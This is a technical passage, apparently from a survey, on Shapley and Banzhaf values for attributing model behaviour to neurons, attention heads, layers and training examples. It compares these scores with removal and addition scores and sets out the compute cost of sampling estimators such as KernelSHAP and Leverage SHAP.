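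Human patients are harder to study because researchers can't choose where a stroke occurs. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* divides the brain into 150 areas, plus one element for the rest. These 151 elements form about 3 × 10⁴⁵ coalitions. Almost none of them match a patient, so a statistical model has to estimate their values. The ranking of regions is the result in lesion research, so a different ranking changes the conclusion about which region supports an ability, even if no treatment depends on it.

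### Pruning filters from an image classifier

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the same idea to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters that each respond to some visual pattern. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images. They used the network's accuracy, without retraining, as v.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters had no effect. Filters were also ranked by their importance for recognising a single class, such as zebras or carousels, and this ranking was compared with four simpler ones, including removal scores. In the four classes shown, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition most. Exact figures are given for a separate comparison with neuron conductance,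 a gradient method. Removing the top twenty filters for carousels left 40% accuracy on that class under the conductance ranking and 8% under the Shapley ranking.

Ghorbani and Zou also used the scores to repair a second network, which classified faces by gender. It was right for only 54.7% of the Black women in a test collection. Removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values raised this to 81.9%, and raised accuracy over the whole collection from 84.9% to 91.7%. When they chose the filters by conductance instead, overall accuracy rose to 88.7%. Because v was measured on the same collection, some of the gain may not carry over to other faces.

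To save computation, Ghorbani and Zou counted further contributions as zero once a network's performance fell below a threshold. The shortcut works because a network that has lost many filters barely functions. Most of a filter's score therefore comes from nearly complete networks, and Neuron Shapley is close to the average effect of removing a filter when a few others are already missing. The Banzhaf value would work poorly here because almost all its weight falls on networks missing about half their filters. If those networks fall below the threshold, every filter scores close to zero.

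Redundancy also made the Shapley values smaller. Ghorbani and Zou trained another copy of the face network with *dropout*, which switches off random filters during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. This copy's scores were closer to zero, and removing its top filters did less damage, although removing the top thirty still destroyed its performance.

### Patching and self-repair

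The usual experiment in language models is activation patching. Corrupting one component in a clean run (noising) gives its removal score, and restoring one in a corrupted run (denoising) gives its addition score. In both cases, later components recompute their outputs from the changed inputs, so both scores include these downstream changes.

When researchers ablate a component, by deleting its contribution or replacing it with an average, later components sometimes compensate for part of what was removed. This is called *self-repair*, and it can hide the component's importance. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it in models of several families and sizes when single attention heads were ablated on ordinary training text. The repair was generally incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.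 If a head contributes 1 directly and later components restore 1.2, its removal score is −0.2 and the head looks harmful.

Some of the self-repair comes from the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the combined output of all the components, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. Small groups of neurons also contribute by erasing less of the signal once the head is removed. On the task where GPT-2 small must name the person who receives a drink, part of the repair comes from heads that normally work against the right answer. When the three name mover heads are removed, two such heads account for 39% of the self-repair, according to *Copy Suppression* (2023). These two heads suppress names that earlier heads have copied, so they have less to suppress without the name movers.

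The rest involves backups that become more active. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When they prevented this by freezing the backups at their original outputs, the model's margin for the right name fell by a further 0.57.

They then tested how well different scores pick out the eight backups from the other heads. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance.

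| Ranking | Probability that a backup ranks higher |
|---|---|
| effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| growth in the ablation effect after the name movers are removed | 0.941 |

The third method requires the researcher to know which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method scored only 0.40.

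None of these rankings is a Shapley or Banzhaf average, but a simplified example shows how those averages would score a backup head. Suppose the backup adds an amount b only when all three name movers are absent and an earlier head, which indicates the right name, is present. Its removal and addition scores are both zero. If the five heads are added in random order, the backup contributes b only when the earlier head comes before it and the name movers come after it. This happens in 6 of the 120 orders, so the Shapley value is b/20. The backup contributes b in only one of the 16 combinations of the other four heads, so the Banzhaf value is b/16. Either average would distinguish the backup from a useless head, but removing the backup after the name movers would reveal the full b.

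### Every coalition of ten heads

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) measured all 1,024 coalitions of ten GPT-2 small heads on the same task. For each head, it reports the addition score (the head's contribution when the other nine are ablated) and quantities that give its smallest and largest contributions to any coalition. Four of the heads show how much these contributions can differ. The S-inhibition head belongs to a group that steers the name movers away from the repeated name.

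| Head | Role | Addition score | Smallest contribution | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |

When restored alone, the name movers do little or even cause harm, perhaps because the heads that would guide them to the right name are missing. A researcher who only restored single heads would rank them low. Any weighted average lies between a head's smallest and largest contributions, so head 8.6 always gets a positive score because its smallest contribution is positive. The ranges of the three name movers all include zero, so their scores could be positive or negative depending on the weights.

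The Shapley value is easy to calculate exactly when there are fewer elements. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides each head into its query, key and value channels, which determine where the head attends and what it passes on. Three channels need only eight measurements. The channels' Shapley values add up to the head's total importance, and the method uses them to weight the connections leading into the head. These weights appear on a circuit diagram and may affect which connections a researcher keeps.

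### Which layers to delete

Pruning tests more directly whether an averaged ranking is better. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and deleting some of them makes it smaller and faster. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats the layers as elements and estimates their Shapley values with a small network that predicts how well the model would perform with any set of layers.

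They compare the result with Shortened-LLaMA, which scores the importance of individual blocks, and with SLEB, which removes redundant blocks one at a time. The table shows the perplexity of Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model, on a collection of Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the text, so lower is better.

| Layers deleted | Shortened-LLaMA | SLEB | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
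| 3 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 36.4 | 19.5 | 18.9 |
| 9 | 82.0 | 27.5 | 24.6 |
| 12 | 304.5 | 58.1 | 38.1 |

The Shapley ranking was far better than Shortened-LLaMA's individual scores, especially when many layers were deleted. It outperformed SLEB by much less, and SLEB did better when only three layers were deleted. SLEB chooses each layer to delete based on the deletions already made, so it can account for a layer becoming necessary once its substitute is gone. This seems to give it much of the benefit of averaging.

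The pattern did not hold everywhere. When Ding and colleagues deleted twelve layers from Llama 3 8B, choosing the layers by Shapley value gave a perplexity of 304.5 on the Wikipedia text, worse than SLEB's 126.9. The Shapley method did better than SLEB on the other two text collections, with 173.5 against 190.6 and 65.9 against 90.0.

Deleting one layer at a time can also miss the best combination, although the loss may be small. In one test, layers 27 and 10 were the two least important individually, and deleting both gave a perplexity of 15.4535. Retesting after the first deletion led to the same pair. Deleting layers 10 and 11 instead gave 15.4279, which is better by less than 0.2%. The choice of layers matters much more when a third of them are removed.

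*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses layer scores to decide how heavily to prune each layer. Some scores named after Shapley don't measure performance. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) scores the experts in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised subnetworks. It values a group of experts by how often the model selects that group. It compares each observed group with an estimate for the same group minus one expert, and never runs the model with an expert disabled. Zhang says the method does not aim to recover the exact Shapley value. Selection counts can't show whether a frequently selected expert is replaceable.

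### Features inside a language model

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether Shapley-based scores for such features predict the effect of changing those features.

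They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using GPT-2 small's features, and calculated each feature's scores on the probes. They then raised the activation of each of 116 features inside GPT-2 itself and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of its effect, for a probe with one hidden layer.

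| Score | Correlation with the size of the effect |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.279 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.278 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.197 |

SHAP was no better than Integrated Gradients, which does not average over coalitions, and neither score predicted the direction of the effect. Averaging could not help on a simpler, linear probe, because each feature adds the same amount to the output whichever others are present. On that probe, SHAP and both gradient scores were identical and predicted the direction with a correlation of 0.256. The probe's raw weights predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.410.

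The weak correlations don't necessarily count against the Shapley value, because the scores and the experiment use different value functions. The scores describe a probe that reads GPT-2's activations, while the experiment measures what GPT-2 does with them. In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences to insert or delete an expression of sentiment. After an insertion, the scores identified the changed features with a probability of 0.792, measured in the same way as for the backup heads. After a deletion, the probability was 0.520, close to chance. On this evidence, averaging has changed the scores of such features without improving the choice of which ones to edit.

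### One example among thousands

Redundancy also occurs among training examples, on a larger scale. If a training set contains thousands of pictures of cats, the model can learn about cats without any one of them. For a small example, suppose a training set has five near-identical pictures, one of them mislabelled. A classifier labels a sixth, similar picture by majority vote among the training pictures present, and guesses if there is a tie or no picture is present. Let v be the probability that it labels the sixth picture correctly.

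| Training picture | Removal score | Addition score | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each of the four labelled correctly | 0 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.16 |
| the mislabelled one | 0 | −0.5 | −0.20 | −0.16 |

With all five pictures present, the correctly labelled ones win the vote four to one, so removing any single picture changes nothing, and the removal score is the same for all five. Both averages distinguish the mislabelled picture from the others because they include smaller sets in which it causes a tie or an error. The addition score also distinguishes it here, but most real models learn nothing useful from a single example.

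Random variation makes real removal scores even less informative. Most neural networks are trained from random initial settings on data in random order, so two models trained on the same data differ slightly. Suppose accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, while removing one of 50,000 examples shifts it by 0.0001 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. A researcher would need to average over about eight million pairs of runs to make the error as small as the effect.

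Ghorbani and Zou introduced the Shapley value for training examples in *Data Shapley* (2019), a year before they applied it to neurons. They found that examples with low values were often outliers or corrupted, and that the values identified valuable examples better than removal scores did. Beta Shapley, which lets the user give more weight to small or large training sets, outperformed the Shapley value in Kwon and Zou's experiments on finding mislabelled examples and choosing examples to train on. Averaging therefore changed which labels someone would check or discard, since removal scores had barely distinguished the examples.

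### Why the Banzhaf value tolerates noise

Wang and Jia found that randomness in training could change the ranking of examples between runs, under both the Shapley value and the removal score. They proved that the Banzhaf value is the most robust semivalue under one definition of robustness, and a short calculation shows why equal weights help.

Suppose a researcher measures v once for every coalition, each time with an independent random error of standard deviation σ. A weighted average of marginal contributions, with weights w(S), then has an error whose variance is

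2σ² · Σ w(S)²

The weights add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, as they are in the Banzhaf value. For ten elements, the standard deviations are:

| Score | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|
| Removal or addition score | 1.41σ |
| Shapley value | 0.22σ |
| Banzhaf value | 0.06σ |

This comparison unfairly favors the Banzhaf value because it uses 1,024 measurements, while the removal score uses two. Measuring those two coalitions 512 times each would reduce the removal score's error to the same 0.06σ. The Banzhaf value's advantage is that the same 1,024 measurements can be used to estimate the values of all ten elements.

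A small error is also of little use if the score is tiny. In the earlier AND of ten elements, a member has a removal score of 1, a Shapley value of 0.1 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.002. Relative to the errors in the table, the removal score is the easiest to detect and the Banzhaf value is by far the hardest.

Wang and Jia's theorem excludes such cases by assumption. It compares two training examples and assumes that, at every coalition size, one is better than the other by at least τ on average over the coalitions of that size. Every semivalue then separates the two by at least τ, so the safest score is the one that errors in v change least. Wang and Jia define the *safety margin* as the size of the smallest error that can reverse the order, measured by the sum of squared errors over all coalitions. The Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue.

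The theorem therefore requires that the better example be better at every size, that an error count the same wherever it occurs, and that the scores be exact. In practice, researchers train on only a sample of coalitions, so the scores contain sampling error. The second condition may also fail, because training runs on small sets can be more erratic than runs on large ones. Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, found that the ordinary Banzhaf value was not always the most robust in experiments. Under their model of the noise, the best choice is still a weighted Banzhaf value, but its inclusion probability p depends on the noise and need not be ½.

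The Banzhaf value's equal weights are less of a problem for training data than for filters. A network that has lost half its filters may be useless, while a model trained on half the examples usually works fairly well, so the coalitions of about half the examples that dominate the Banzhaf value are informative. In Wang and Jia's experiments, the Banzhaf value did better than other semivalues at detecting wrong labels and at weighting examples during training.

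### Choosing a training set

Selecting the training examples with the highest scores doesn't always give the best set. Suppose X and X′ are exact copies that raise accuracy by 10 points if at least one is present, and Y always adds 4 points. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 5 for X, 5 for X′ and 4 for Y. Selecting the two highest-scoring examples, X and X′, therefore adds 10 points, while selecting X and Y would add 14.

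| Number of examples to keep | Choice by Shapley or Banzhaf value | Gain | Choice by removal score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | X and X′ | 10 | Y and one copy | 14 |
| 1 | one copy | 10 | Y | 4 |

The removal scores are 0, 0 and 4. They correctly show that one copy is dispensable, but not that discarding both would do harm. The averages give both copies credit even though only one is needed, so selecting by them keeps a useless duplicate when there is room for two examples. Recalculating the removal scores after each deletion would give the best choice in both rows, as SLEB's approach would with layers.

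*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* shows that, without restrictions on v, choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values can be no better than choosing at random. But this method selects the best set if each example has a fixed amount of quality and v always rises with the set's total quality. A higher-quality example then contributes more to every coalition, so the ranking is correct at every size. Copies such as X and X′ break this condition because the second adds nothing once the first is present.

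A stable ranking can therefore be consistently wrong for the task. In the example with X, X′ and Y, both averages would rank the two copies above Y, however precisely someone measured v.

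## What does averaging cost to compute?

The compute needed for a set of scores is the number of evaluations of v multiplied by the compute each evaluation takes. Computing all n removal scores takes n + 1 evaluations, one of v(N) and one of v(N \ {i}) for each element i. The addition scores also take n + 1. Exact Shapley or Banzhaf values take 2ⁿ, one for every coalition.

| Elements | Removal scores | Removal and addition scores | Exact averages |
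|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | 26 | 4,096 |
| 20 | 21 | 42 | 1,048,576 |
| 144 | 145 | 290 | 2.2 × 10⁴³ |

If one forward pass takes a hundredth of a second, the necessity and sufficiency tests on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small take about three seconds per prompt, and exact averages for 20 elements take about three hours. If each evaluation requires retraining a model for one minute, exact averages take almost three days for 12 elements and two years for 20. If v averages the output over 100 replacement values, each evaluation of v requires 100 forward passes.

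Naudot and colleagues count n · 2ⁿ calls to a language model when a program generates new answers for every marginal contribution. For ten symptoms, that is 10,240 calls, compared with 1,024 if the program stores and reuses each answer. A sliding window of three symptoms needs at most 64 calls, and the removal scores need 11.

A method that only measures v needs all 2ⁿ evaluations to guarantee exact averages. Every v(S) has a nonzero weight in every element's formula, so a different value for one unmeasured coalition would change all the scores. But the change is usually tiny, so a sample of coalitions can give a good estimate.

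### Random orders

The simplest estimator, permutation sampling, replaces the n! possible orders with a random selection.

1. Put the elements in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time to the empty system and measure v after each step.
3. Credit each change in v to the element that has just joined.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each element's credits.

Since v(∅) and v(N) are the same in every order, each order needs only n − 1 new evaluations. The estimates always sum to the correct total, so satisfying the efficiency axiom is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

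Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, shows how many orders are enough. If an element's contributions all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the average over m orders misses its Shapley value by ε or more is at most 2 · exp(−2mε²). For n elements, the probability of at least one such miss is at most n times as large. To keep it below δ, the researcher needs

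m ≥ ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

With 144 elements, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the number of orders is ln(5,760) / 0.005, or 1,732. These orders require 1,732 × 143 + 2 evaluations, about 248,000, compared with 145 for the removal scores. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of orders, as does allowing contributions between −1 and 1.

The number of elements matters much less, because it appears inside a logarithm. For 12 elements, the formula still requires 1,235 orders, which take 13,587 evaluations. Exact calculation would take only 4,096, one for each coalition.

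An error of 0.05 is also large when there are 144 elements. If v rises from 0 to 1, the average Shapley value is 1/144, or about 0.007, so the guarantee allows an error seven times the average score. The actual error is usually much smaller, because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case. In an OR of 144 elements, each element contributes 1 in 1/144 of the orders and 0 in the rest. After 1,732 sampled orders, the standard deviation of its estimate is about 0.002, which is still 29% of its score.

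### Sampling along g(p)

The Shapley value is also the average, over p from 0 to 1, of g(p), an element's expected contribution when each other element is present with probability p. Okhrati and Lipani estimate it by drawing a few random coalitions, usually two, at each of a set of evenly spaced values of p and measuring every element's contribution. Each coalition takes n + 1 evaluations, one for the coalition itself and one for each of the n elements added or removed.

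A second version draws coalitions only for p up to ½ and reuses each one by swapping its present and absent elements. Each element is present with probability p in the original and 1 − p in the complement. On two datasets, the approach gave less variable estimates than permutation sampling with the same number of samples.

At the ends of the curve no sampling is needed, since g(0) is the addition score and g(1) is the removal score. Simpson's rule, a standard formula for approximating an integral, combines these with the value in the middle:

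Shapley value ≈ (addition score + 4 × Banzhaf value + removal score) / 6

In the running example, where the behaviour needs A and at least one of B and C, this gives (0 + 3 + 1)/6 = 2/3 for A and (0 + 1 + 0)/6 = 1/6 for B. Both values are exact because Simpson's rule is exact for polynomials of degree three or less, and g has degree at most three if no interaction involves more than four elements. With larger interactions the formula can be far off. In an AND of 144 elements, it gives each element about 1/6 instead of 1/144.

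Liu and colleagues use 11 points for up to 20 elements and 21 points for more. Their sampler works as follows.

1. Calculate the two end points exactly.
2. Divide a sample of coalitions among the interior points in proportion to p(1 − p), so that points near the middle get the most.
3. At each point, group the coalitions by size and draw from the sizes more evenly than coin flips would.
4. Weight the results to correct for this change, and combine the points with Simpson's rule.

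Without the third step, nearly all the sampled coalitions would have about pn members. The nominal sample is five coalitions per element, but the actual number of evaluations can differ because the sampler measures every coalition of a given size when there are at most 100 of them. Using more points on the curve reduces the error for large interactions but does not remove it. For an AND of 144 elements, 21 points give each element 0.017 instead of the correct value of about 0.007, even if every point is exact.

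They tested the sampler by removing the highest-ranked features one at a time and retraining the model after each removal. A ranking scored well if performance fell quickly, and the earliest removals counted most. The table shows the results for a LightGBM model, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicts the strength of a building material from 15 features. FESP, the rule described earlier, mixes the values of single elements with the values of sets missing one element.

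| Method | Running time | Ranking score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FESP | 1.77 s | 0.4244 |
| Owen sampler | 14.70 s | 0.5319 |
| Exact Shapley value | 11.58 min | 0.5320 |

The extra 13 seconds produced a better ranking here. Extra time helped less on crime data with 121 features and a neural network called TabM, where FESP scored 0.2319 in about two minutes and the sampler scored 0.2409 in 28 minutes. These scores do not measure estimation error. If they did, the sampler could not have scored higher (0.0732) than the exact Shapley value (0.0700) on census data with LightGBM.

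### One coalition for every Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value of i is the mean of v over coalitions that contain i minus the mean over those that don't. Every coalition falls into one of these two groups for each element, so one evaluation of v can update all n scores. Wang and Jia called this *maximum sample reuse*.

Suppose that coin flips in the running example produce {A, B}, {A}, {C} and {B, C}, with values 1, 0, 0 and 0.

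| Element | Mean with it | Mean without it | Estimate | Exact Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

Four evaluations produced three scores, but C's score is negative even though adding C never lowers v. The error arises because the evaluated coalitions with C happened to contain A less often than those without C. Permutation sampling cannot produce this error because it compares coalitions that differ by only one element.

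With enough coalitions, these accidental differences average out. If v lies between 0 and 1, we can subtract ½ from every value without changing the scores. Each coalition then supplies, for each element, a number between −1 and 1 whose expected value is the Banzhaf value: 2(v(S) − ½) if the element is present, and the negative of that if it is absent. Hoeffding's inequality now requires

m ≥ 2 · ln(2n/δ) / ε²

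For 144 elements and the same error and failure probability as before, this is 6,927 evaluations, about one thirty-sixth as many as permutation sampling requires. This count grows only with the logarithm of n. Wang and Jia's bound has the same form, with an extra factor of n if the researcher wants to limit the combined error of all the scores. The caution about small scores applies even more strongly here, since Banzhaf values in large systems can be tiny.

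This reuse suits the Banzhaf value because it gives every coalition the same weight for every element. Shapley weights depend on the coalition's size and on whether the element belongs to it. One can still estimate the "with" and "without" parts of the Shapley value separately, but Musco and Witter report in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) that this tends to work poorly because each part varies so much.

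### Sampling the regression

KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values as the coefficients of an additive model, which it fits to a sample of coalitions instead of all 2ⁿ. The sample always includes the empty coalition and the full set, and every other coalition in it helps determine all the coefficients.

If v is additive, the fit is exact once the sampled coalitions determine every coefficient, as *Shapley Values* (2025) notes. The removal scores are also exact in that case, and they take n + 1 evaluations. Averaging is needed only when elements interact, and interactions also make the regression noisy. Musco and Witter express this with a ratio γ, which is the weighted squared error of the best additive fit divided by the weighted squared size of the differences in value that the fit explains. γ is 0 in an additive system and 2 in the running example. Their upper bound on the estimation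 error is proportional to γ, and the error grew with γ in their experiments.

*Paired sampling* measures each sampled coalition S and its complement N \ S. In an AND of two elements, half the difference v(S) − v(N \ S) is −½ for the empty coalition, 0 for either element alone and ½ for both together. This function is additive, so the interaction has disappeared. The same happens in any system whose interactions involve only pairs. Taking half the difference doesn't change the Shapley value, which is the same for v and its dual. In Musco and Witter's experiments, pairing cut the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more.

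The other refinement changes which coalitions the researcher samples. KernelSHAP samples very small and very large coalitions most often. Musco and Witter instead sample by *leverage score*, which measures how much one data point can influence a regression. They prove that a coalition with s members has a leverage score of 1/C(n, s). The researcher therefore picks a size at random from 1 to n − 1, then a random coalition of that size. Their method, Leverage SHAP, combines this sampling with pairing and avoids measuring the same coalition twice.

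They compared the methods on tree models, whose exact Shapley values are known, allowing each method ten evaluations per feature. The table shows the median squared error as a fraction of the squared size of the exact scores. The optimised version of KernelSHAP, from the widely used SHAP software, also pairs coalitions and avoids repeats.

| Dataset | Plain KernelSHAP | Optimised KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
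|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.0177 | 0.00205 | 0.00012 |
| Adult | 0.0412 | 0.00491 | 0.00102 |
| NHANES | 0.0380 | 0.00408 | 0.00232 |
| Communities | 0.0876 | 0.0161 | 0.00916 |

After taking square roots, the typical error on the Communities data is about 30% of the size of the scores for plain KernelSHAP and 10% for Leverage SHAP. These errors are for a budget five times what the removal and addition scores together would need.

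### What the published bounds promise

Musco and Witter prove that a number of evaluations proportional to

n · log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

is enough for an additive model whose squared error is at most 1 + ε times that of the best one, with probability 1 − δ. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* gives sufficient sample sizes for its own error analysis to apply. They are proportional to n · log⁴n for KernelSHAP and n · log²n for Leverage SHAP.

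*Adalina* (2026) includes the constants in its bounds for two unbiased variants of KernelSHAP. If v lies between −1 and 1 and the combined error of all 144 scores must stay within 0.05 with at least 95% probability, the formulas give about 8 million evaluations for the standard sampling rule and 76 million for leverage sampling. Both figures are upper limits, so they don't show that leverage sampling performs worse. Researchers who can run only a few thousand evaluations have to judge accuracy from the spread of repeated estimates, because bounds like these are far too loose.

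### Modelling the interactions

Since interactions cause the regression's error, several newer estimators model some of them. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's additive model. Its bound has the same form as Musco and Witter's, but with the number of terms in place of n. Including every pair of 144 elements raises this number from 144 to 10,440, so the extra terms help only if the budget is large or the researcher can leave most of them out.

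Regression-adjusted sampling fits a flexible model, such as an ensemble of trees, to the measured coalitions and calculates the model's scores exactly. It then uses random coalitions to estimate the scores of the remainder, v minus the model, and adds the two sets of scores. If the model accounts for 90% of the variance of v, the sampling variance falls roughly tenfold. The same idea works for the Banzhaf value, where Kernel Banzhaf provides the simpler regression, which weights all coalitions equally.

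All of these methods decide how to sample before seeing any results. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of coalitions using the results from earlier pairs. It models v with a Gaussian process, which predicts the values of unmeasured coalitions and how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks the pair expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. This can concentrate the sample on the elements whose scores are least certain, whereas the usual schemes distinguish coalitions only by size.

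ShapleyOG was compared with six other estimators on 15 problems with 13 to 111 elements, using 256 to 8,192 evaluations. The alternatives included Leverage SHAP, regression-adjusted sampling and OddSHAP, which fits a polynomial to the part of v that remains after pairing. ShapleyOG's average rank across the problems was between 1.3 and 1.5 at every budget, where 1 is best, and OddSHAP came next at 2.0 to 2.6. ShapleyOG needed up to half as many evaluations for the same accuracy. It did worse on a few problems with 20 or fewer elements, and on one problem with 13 elements its average rank was never better than 3.1.

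ShapleyOG also takes time to choose the coalitions, around 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations on the larger problems. OddSHAP therefore reaches a given accuracy sooner if one evaluation takes a hundredth of a second. When an evaluation took a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG had the lower error for the same total time.

### Where exact values are cheap

Some value functions have a known structure that makes measuring all the coalitions unnecessary. The simplest is a product, in which each element j multiplies the value by bⱼ if it is present and by aⱼ if it is absent. Because the elements are independent when we sample along g(p), the expected value of the product is the product of the expected factors:

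g(p) = (bᵢ − aᵢ) · product over j ≠ i of [(1 − p)·aⱼ + p·bⱼ]

At p = ½ this gives the Banzhaf value after a single pass through the elements. Gauss–Legendre quadrature gives the Shapley value as a weighted sum of the values of g at ⌈n/2⌉ points. The result is exact because g is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1.

In *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, Wei and Wei (2025) apply such formulas to networks in which each device independently detects an event with some probability. For 100 devices, they calculate one score by quadrature and derive close approximations of the others from it. This took 18,000 arithmetic operations, with errors below 0.0000004. Permutation sampling with 100,000 orders took 40 million operations and had an error of 0.0008.

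A decision tree's prediction is a sum of products, one for each leaf. A leaf contributes its prediction only if every condition on the path to it holds, and whether a feature satisfies its conditions depends on whether it has its real value or a replacement. By linearity, the scores for a tree are the sums of the scores for its leaves, and the scores for an ensemble are the sums of the scores for its trees. TreeSHAP uses the structure of trees similarly, and took less than 0.3 seconds on each dataset in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Their exact Shapley calculation took 11.58 minutes, but the times are not directly comparable. TreeSHAP explains the predictions of one fixed model, whereas the exact calculation explained how well the model performs when retrained on each subset of features.

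Shapley values are also easy to compute for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Suppose a classifier copies the label of the nearest training example, and the three training examples, from nearest to farthest, have the right, wrong and right labels. The farthest example affects the prediction only if it is added first, so its Shapley value is 1/3. A recursion that Wei and Wei cite then gives 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 for the middle example and −1/6 + 1 = 5/6 for the nearest. Sorting the examples by distance takes the most computation.

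Shapley values can also be computed exactly for some Gaussian processes, used here as the model to be explained rather than as a tool for sampling. In *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025) study models that split each prediction into one component for every group of features. The paper defines v(S) as the sum of the components whose features all belong to S, so each component is a dividend. The number of dividends grows exponentially with the number of features, n, but a recursion adds up their shares in a number of steps proportional to n². The speedup depends on this choice of v, which agrees with averaging over absent features only if the features are independent.

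### Why a general shortcut is unlikely

Knowing the formula for v does not always help. For any logical formula over a set of switches, we can add an element i such that the behaviour occurs exactly when the formula is true and i is present. The marginal contribution of i is 1 for each coalition of switches that makes the formula true and 0 for every other coalition. Its Shapley and Banzhaf values are therefore positive if some setting of the switches makes the formula true, and zero otherwise. An estimate guaranteed to be within 50% of either value would show whether such a setting exists. Deciding this for an arbitrary formula is NP-hard, so computing the estimate is too. Musco and Witter also note that estimating Shapley values to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard.

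This result doesn't apply to sampling, because sampling guarantees an absolute error such as 0.05, not a percentage error. If only one setting in a trillion makes the formula true, an estimate of zero is well within that error, but you can't tell from it whether i ever matters.

### Explainers that answer in one pass

A company that explains every loan decision needs scores for thousands of inputs, each with its own v. Musco and Witter point to methods that use information from one input to reduce the computation needed for another. One approach trains a neural network to output the Shapley values directly. At each training step, the network outputs scores for an input and is adjusted to reduce their KernelSHAP error on a few random coalitions. Training doesn't require exact Shapley values, and afterwards each explanation takes one forward pass.

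A learned explainer saves computation only if it explains enough inputs. If training uses 10 million evaluations and sampling would use 1,000 per input, the explainer starts saving evaluations after 10,000 inputs. A researcher studying one behaviour averaged over a fixed dataset has a single v, so the explainer saves nothing. The explainer can also be wrong about an unusual input, and its output alone doesn't reveal the error. A researcher can check it against ordinary sampling on a few inputs.

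### The extra cost of pairs

With 144 elements there are 10,296 pairs. To find how each pair interacts in the intact system, the researcher removes each element and each pair once, which takes 10,441 evaluations. Repeating this from the empty system doubles the total to 20,882, whereas the single scores take 290.

The number of evaluations needed for averages need not grow as much, because one random coalition can update the scores of every pair as well as every element. For each pair, the researcher sorts the same coalitions into four groups: those with both elements, only the first, only the second, or neither. The Banzhaf interaction is the mean value with both, minus the means with only the first and only the second, plus the mean with neither. The calculation that gave 6,927 evaluations for single elements gives 41,371 for pairs with the same error guarantee, which is about six times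 as many evaluations for over 70 times as many scores.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a model has 144 components, of which only three matter, and the three behave like A, B and C in the running example. The researcher does not know this and can run at most 2,900 evaluations, about 20 per component. The exact Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. The table shows the typical error of four ways to estimate these values.

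| Method | Evaluations | Error for A | Error for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| midpoint of removal and addition scores | 290 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 20 random orders | 2,862 | 0.105 | 0.083 |
| three points of g(p), with 18 random coalitions at the middle and every element tested in each | 2,900 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| three points of g(p), with 2,610 random coalitions at the middle and maximum sample reuse | 2,900 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

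The midpoint's error is the same every time, while the other three errors are standard deviations that shrink with more evaluations. Permutation sampling becomes more accurate than the midpoint only after about five orders (717 evaluations) for B and eight (1,146) for A. If no interaction involves more than two elements, the midpoint is exact, and using more evaluations for sampling would only add noise.

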